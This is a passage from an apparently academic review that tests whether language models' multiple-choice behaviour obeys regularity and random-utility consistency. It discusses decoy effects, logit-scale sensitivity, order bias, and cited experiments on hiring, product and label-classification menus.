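Llama 3.1 8B gets the best score largely because its logits respond weakly to everything. Measured in points of return, adding c moves it more than twice as far as it moves Gemma 4 31B, which has the worst score. The fine-tuning experiments also show that the index depends on the logit scale. Buchanan and Foster trained three otherwise identical versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have κ values of 1, 2 and 4, and the index fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then 0.496. The scale doesn't fully explain this drop, though, because the equivalent shift grew about elevenfold while κ only quadrupled.

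Sampling error lowers the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, which answered each three-option menu 50 times. At a 60/40 split, log-odds estimated from 50 answers have a standard error of about 0.29. The open-weight models' logits are exact, so sampling error can't explain their shifts, which contradict both accounts in their fixed forms.

These results don't help decide between the two accounts, because Buchanan and Foster don't report c's own share, and c is dominated only in the mean-risk sense.

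### Can an extra option raise another's share?

*Regularity*, which Gul and Pesendorfer call monotonicity, is the rule that adding an option to a menu never raises the share of an option already on it. Every random utility model in the broad sense satisfies it, because any ranking that puts a first among a, b and c also puts a first among a and b.

A chooser who narrows the menu before choosing can violate regularity. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) considers choosers who discard some options and then apply the logit formula to the rest. It proves that regularity holds for every set of logit utilities only if the discarding step is consistent with maximising a utility.

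Regularity also limits how far the odds can move. Suppose adding c multiplies the odds of a to b by m, where m is greater than 1. If a's share can't rise, b's share must fall to at most 1/m of its original value, and c has to take up the difference:

$$P(c) \ge P(b)\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right),$$

where P(b) is b's share before c joins the menu. After a fifteenfold change on a 60/40 menu, c would need at least 37% if a gained and 56% if b gained. A dominated option is unlikely to get that much, so a shift of this size on an evenly split menu would almost certainly break regularity. On a 99/1 menu, c would need only 0.9% if the favourite gained, but 92% if the other option did.

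The index doesn't record the starting split or the direction of the shift, so Buchanan and Foster's published scores don't establish that any model broke the rule. The logits from the open-weight models would show whether any did.

### Decoys

A *decoy* is an option that one of the other options dominates and another doesn't. On a menu with a sure $40 and the $100 ticket, the $90 ticket would be a decoy for the $100 ticket. Both simple accounts predict that adding it can't raise the $100 ticket's share, but there is direct evidence that people often violate this prediction. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases in British grocery stores and found that dominated wines made shoppers more likely to buy the wine that dominated them.

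Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found the same effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each model to act as a recruiter and hire one candidate for each of six jobs, based on two qualifications that they described as equally important. In one example, the target candidate for a nursing job had 3 years' experience of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care, and the competitor had 6 years and 3 years. The decoy had 2 and 5, worse than the target on both but better than the competitor on patient care.

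The researchers read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and took 100 samples from GPT-4 for each of the six orders of the candidates. Adding the decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs in GPT-3.5 and for five of the six in GPT-4. These increases violate regularity, so no stable distribution over rankings can explain them. The effect persisted when the prompt warned about decoys. Adding candidates that both the target and the competitor dominated had little effect on the shares.

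*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found decoy effects in several GPT models, including repulsion, in which a decoy makes the target less popular.

An added option can have a large effect even if it isn't a decoy and is rarely chosen. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example in which models answer a survey question about the importance of family. Removing the rarely chosen answer "not at all important" lowers the share of "very important" from 84% to 75% and raises "not very important" from 7% to 15%. Adding the rare answer back would raise the share of "very important", which breaks the rule that adding an option can't increase the share of an existing one.

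The evidence for current models is broader but less specific. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash choose from menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches. The 8,807 menus included every pair and every set of three, plus 3% of the menus of each larger size. Each model answered 2,000 times per menu, with the watches in random order.

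The researchers then tested whether a single distribution over rankings could produce all the shares. They rejected this hypothesis for both models (p < 0.001 for each). The rejection applies to additive noise as well as random preference, because fixed utilities with random errors also produce a distribution over rankings.

The violations aren't small. If every menu had been a pair, the distance for GPT-6 Luna would mean that its choice shares were typically about 10 percentage points from the nearest consistent shares, and the distance for DeepSeek V4 Flash would mean a gap of about 5 points. But Chang and colleagues don't report regularity separately, and with this many options a model can obey regularity and still fail their test. The test also doesn't rule out a persona mixture that changes from menu to menu.

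### A hosted model with longer menus

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (October 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls. In the main tasks, Jev had to choose the right label for a request, such as a question to a bank.

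For each request, the researchers took the correct label and the strongest wrong one, added a third label in every possible position, and measured the change in log-odds between the original two. They focused on 647 requests for which both labels had a real chance of being chosen. Identical calls to Jev give slightly different probabilities, so they repeated each menu and subtracted this noise.

The closest equivalent to a dominated option was a label from an unrelated subject. It received at most 0.1% of the probability, but on the two main sets of requests it typically shifted the log-odds between the original two options by 0.20 to 0.23. Regularity says that adding an option can't make an existing one more likely. If the original options were split 60/40, a shift of 0.2 would be consistent with regularity only if the added label took at least 7% of the probability. Regularity therefore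 almost certainly fails on some requests, although Rajput and colleagues leave a direct test to future work.

In another test, the added option was a paraphrase of the wrong label. Logit choice predicts that a paraphrase as strong as the original would cut the correct label's share from 66% to about 49%. The share fell only to 64%, and the paraphrase took nearly all of its 12% from the wrong label. A mixture of rankings can explain this, because a ranking that puts the correct label above the wrong one should also put the correct label above the paraphrase. But it can't explain the shifts that occurred when unrelated labels were added.

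The shifts grew with the length of the menu, reaching about 1 unit of log-odds at 255 options. Adding one option shifted Kev-4B, which scores each option separately before turning the scores into probabilities, by only 0.01 to 0.03, but it shifted Qwen3.5-4B, which read the whole list in its prompt, by 0.70 to 1.10. The shifts may therefore occur because reading the options together lets each one affect how the model scores the others. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed nearly all of this dependence, but Jev then picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often.

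### Could order bias cause the shifts?

Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position makes the odds likely to change when options are added. Order clearly matters on long menus. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), combining a model's answers across different orderings of 160 options raised accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points on two tasks.

Order bias can violate regularity even when every order counts equally. Suppose a model slightly prefers a to b, strongly prefers both to c, and has a bias towards the first option that is strong enough to override the slight preference but not the strong ones. When offered only a and b, it always picks the first, so the pooled shares are 50% each. When c is added, the model picks a whenever c comes first, which happens in a third of the orders. The pooled shares become 67% for a, 33% for b and 0% for c, although the model's preferences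 haven't changed. This could account for some of the violations that Chang and colleagues found, because they pool answers across random orders.

The order effect in the example can't fully explain the hiring results. It always helps the option that the model already slightly prefers, whichever option dominates c. But in the hiring results, the competitor gained instead of the target when the competitor dominated the decoy.

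Order bias is also a weak explanation for Buchanan and Foster's results. They remove any constant bias from the log-odds instead of pooling shares, so order bias could explain the results only if it changed when c joined the menu. Their evidence for a link is that models with a strong label bias often have a low index of unchanged odds, but the rank correlation across the twelve models is only about 0.4, which could easily be chance.

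Changing the wording of the prompt gives a better comparison, because the model stays the same. Buchanan and Foster's label-symmetry index is 1 when a model gives identical portfolios equal probability under both labels. A more neutral wording lowered this index from 0.797 to 0.173 for Gemma 2 9B but barely changed the model's index of unchanged odds, which went from 0.327 to 0.349. For Ministral 3 8B, a terse list of figures raised label symmetry from 0.088 to 0.725 but unchanged odds only from 0.824 to 0.860. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had almost perfect label symmetry, at 0.997, but scored only 0.587 for unchanged odds.

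Placing c last is a more direct check because a and b keep their positions from the two-option menu. Rajput and colleagues did this with both orders of the original labels. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer still shifted the log-odds by 0.10 towards the correct answer, compared with 0.18 when the added label came first.
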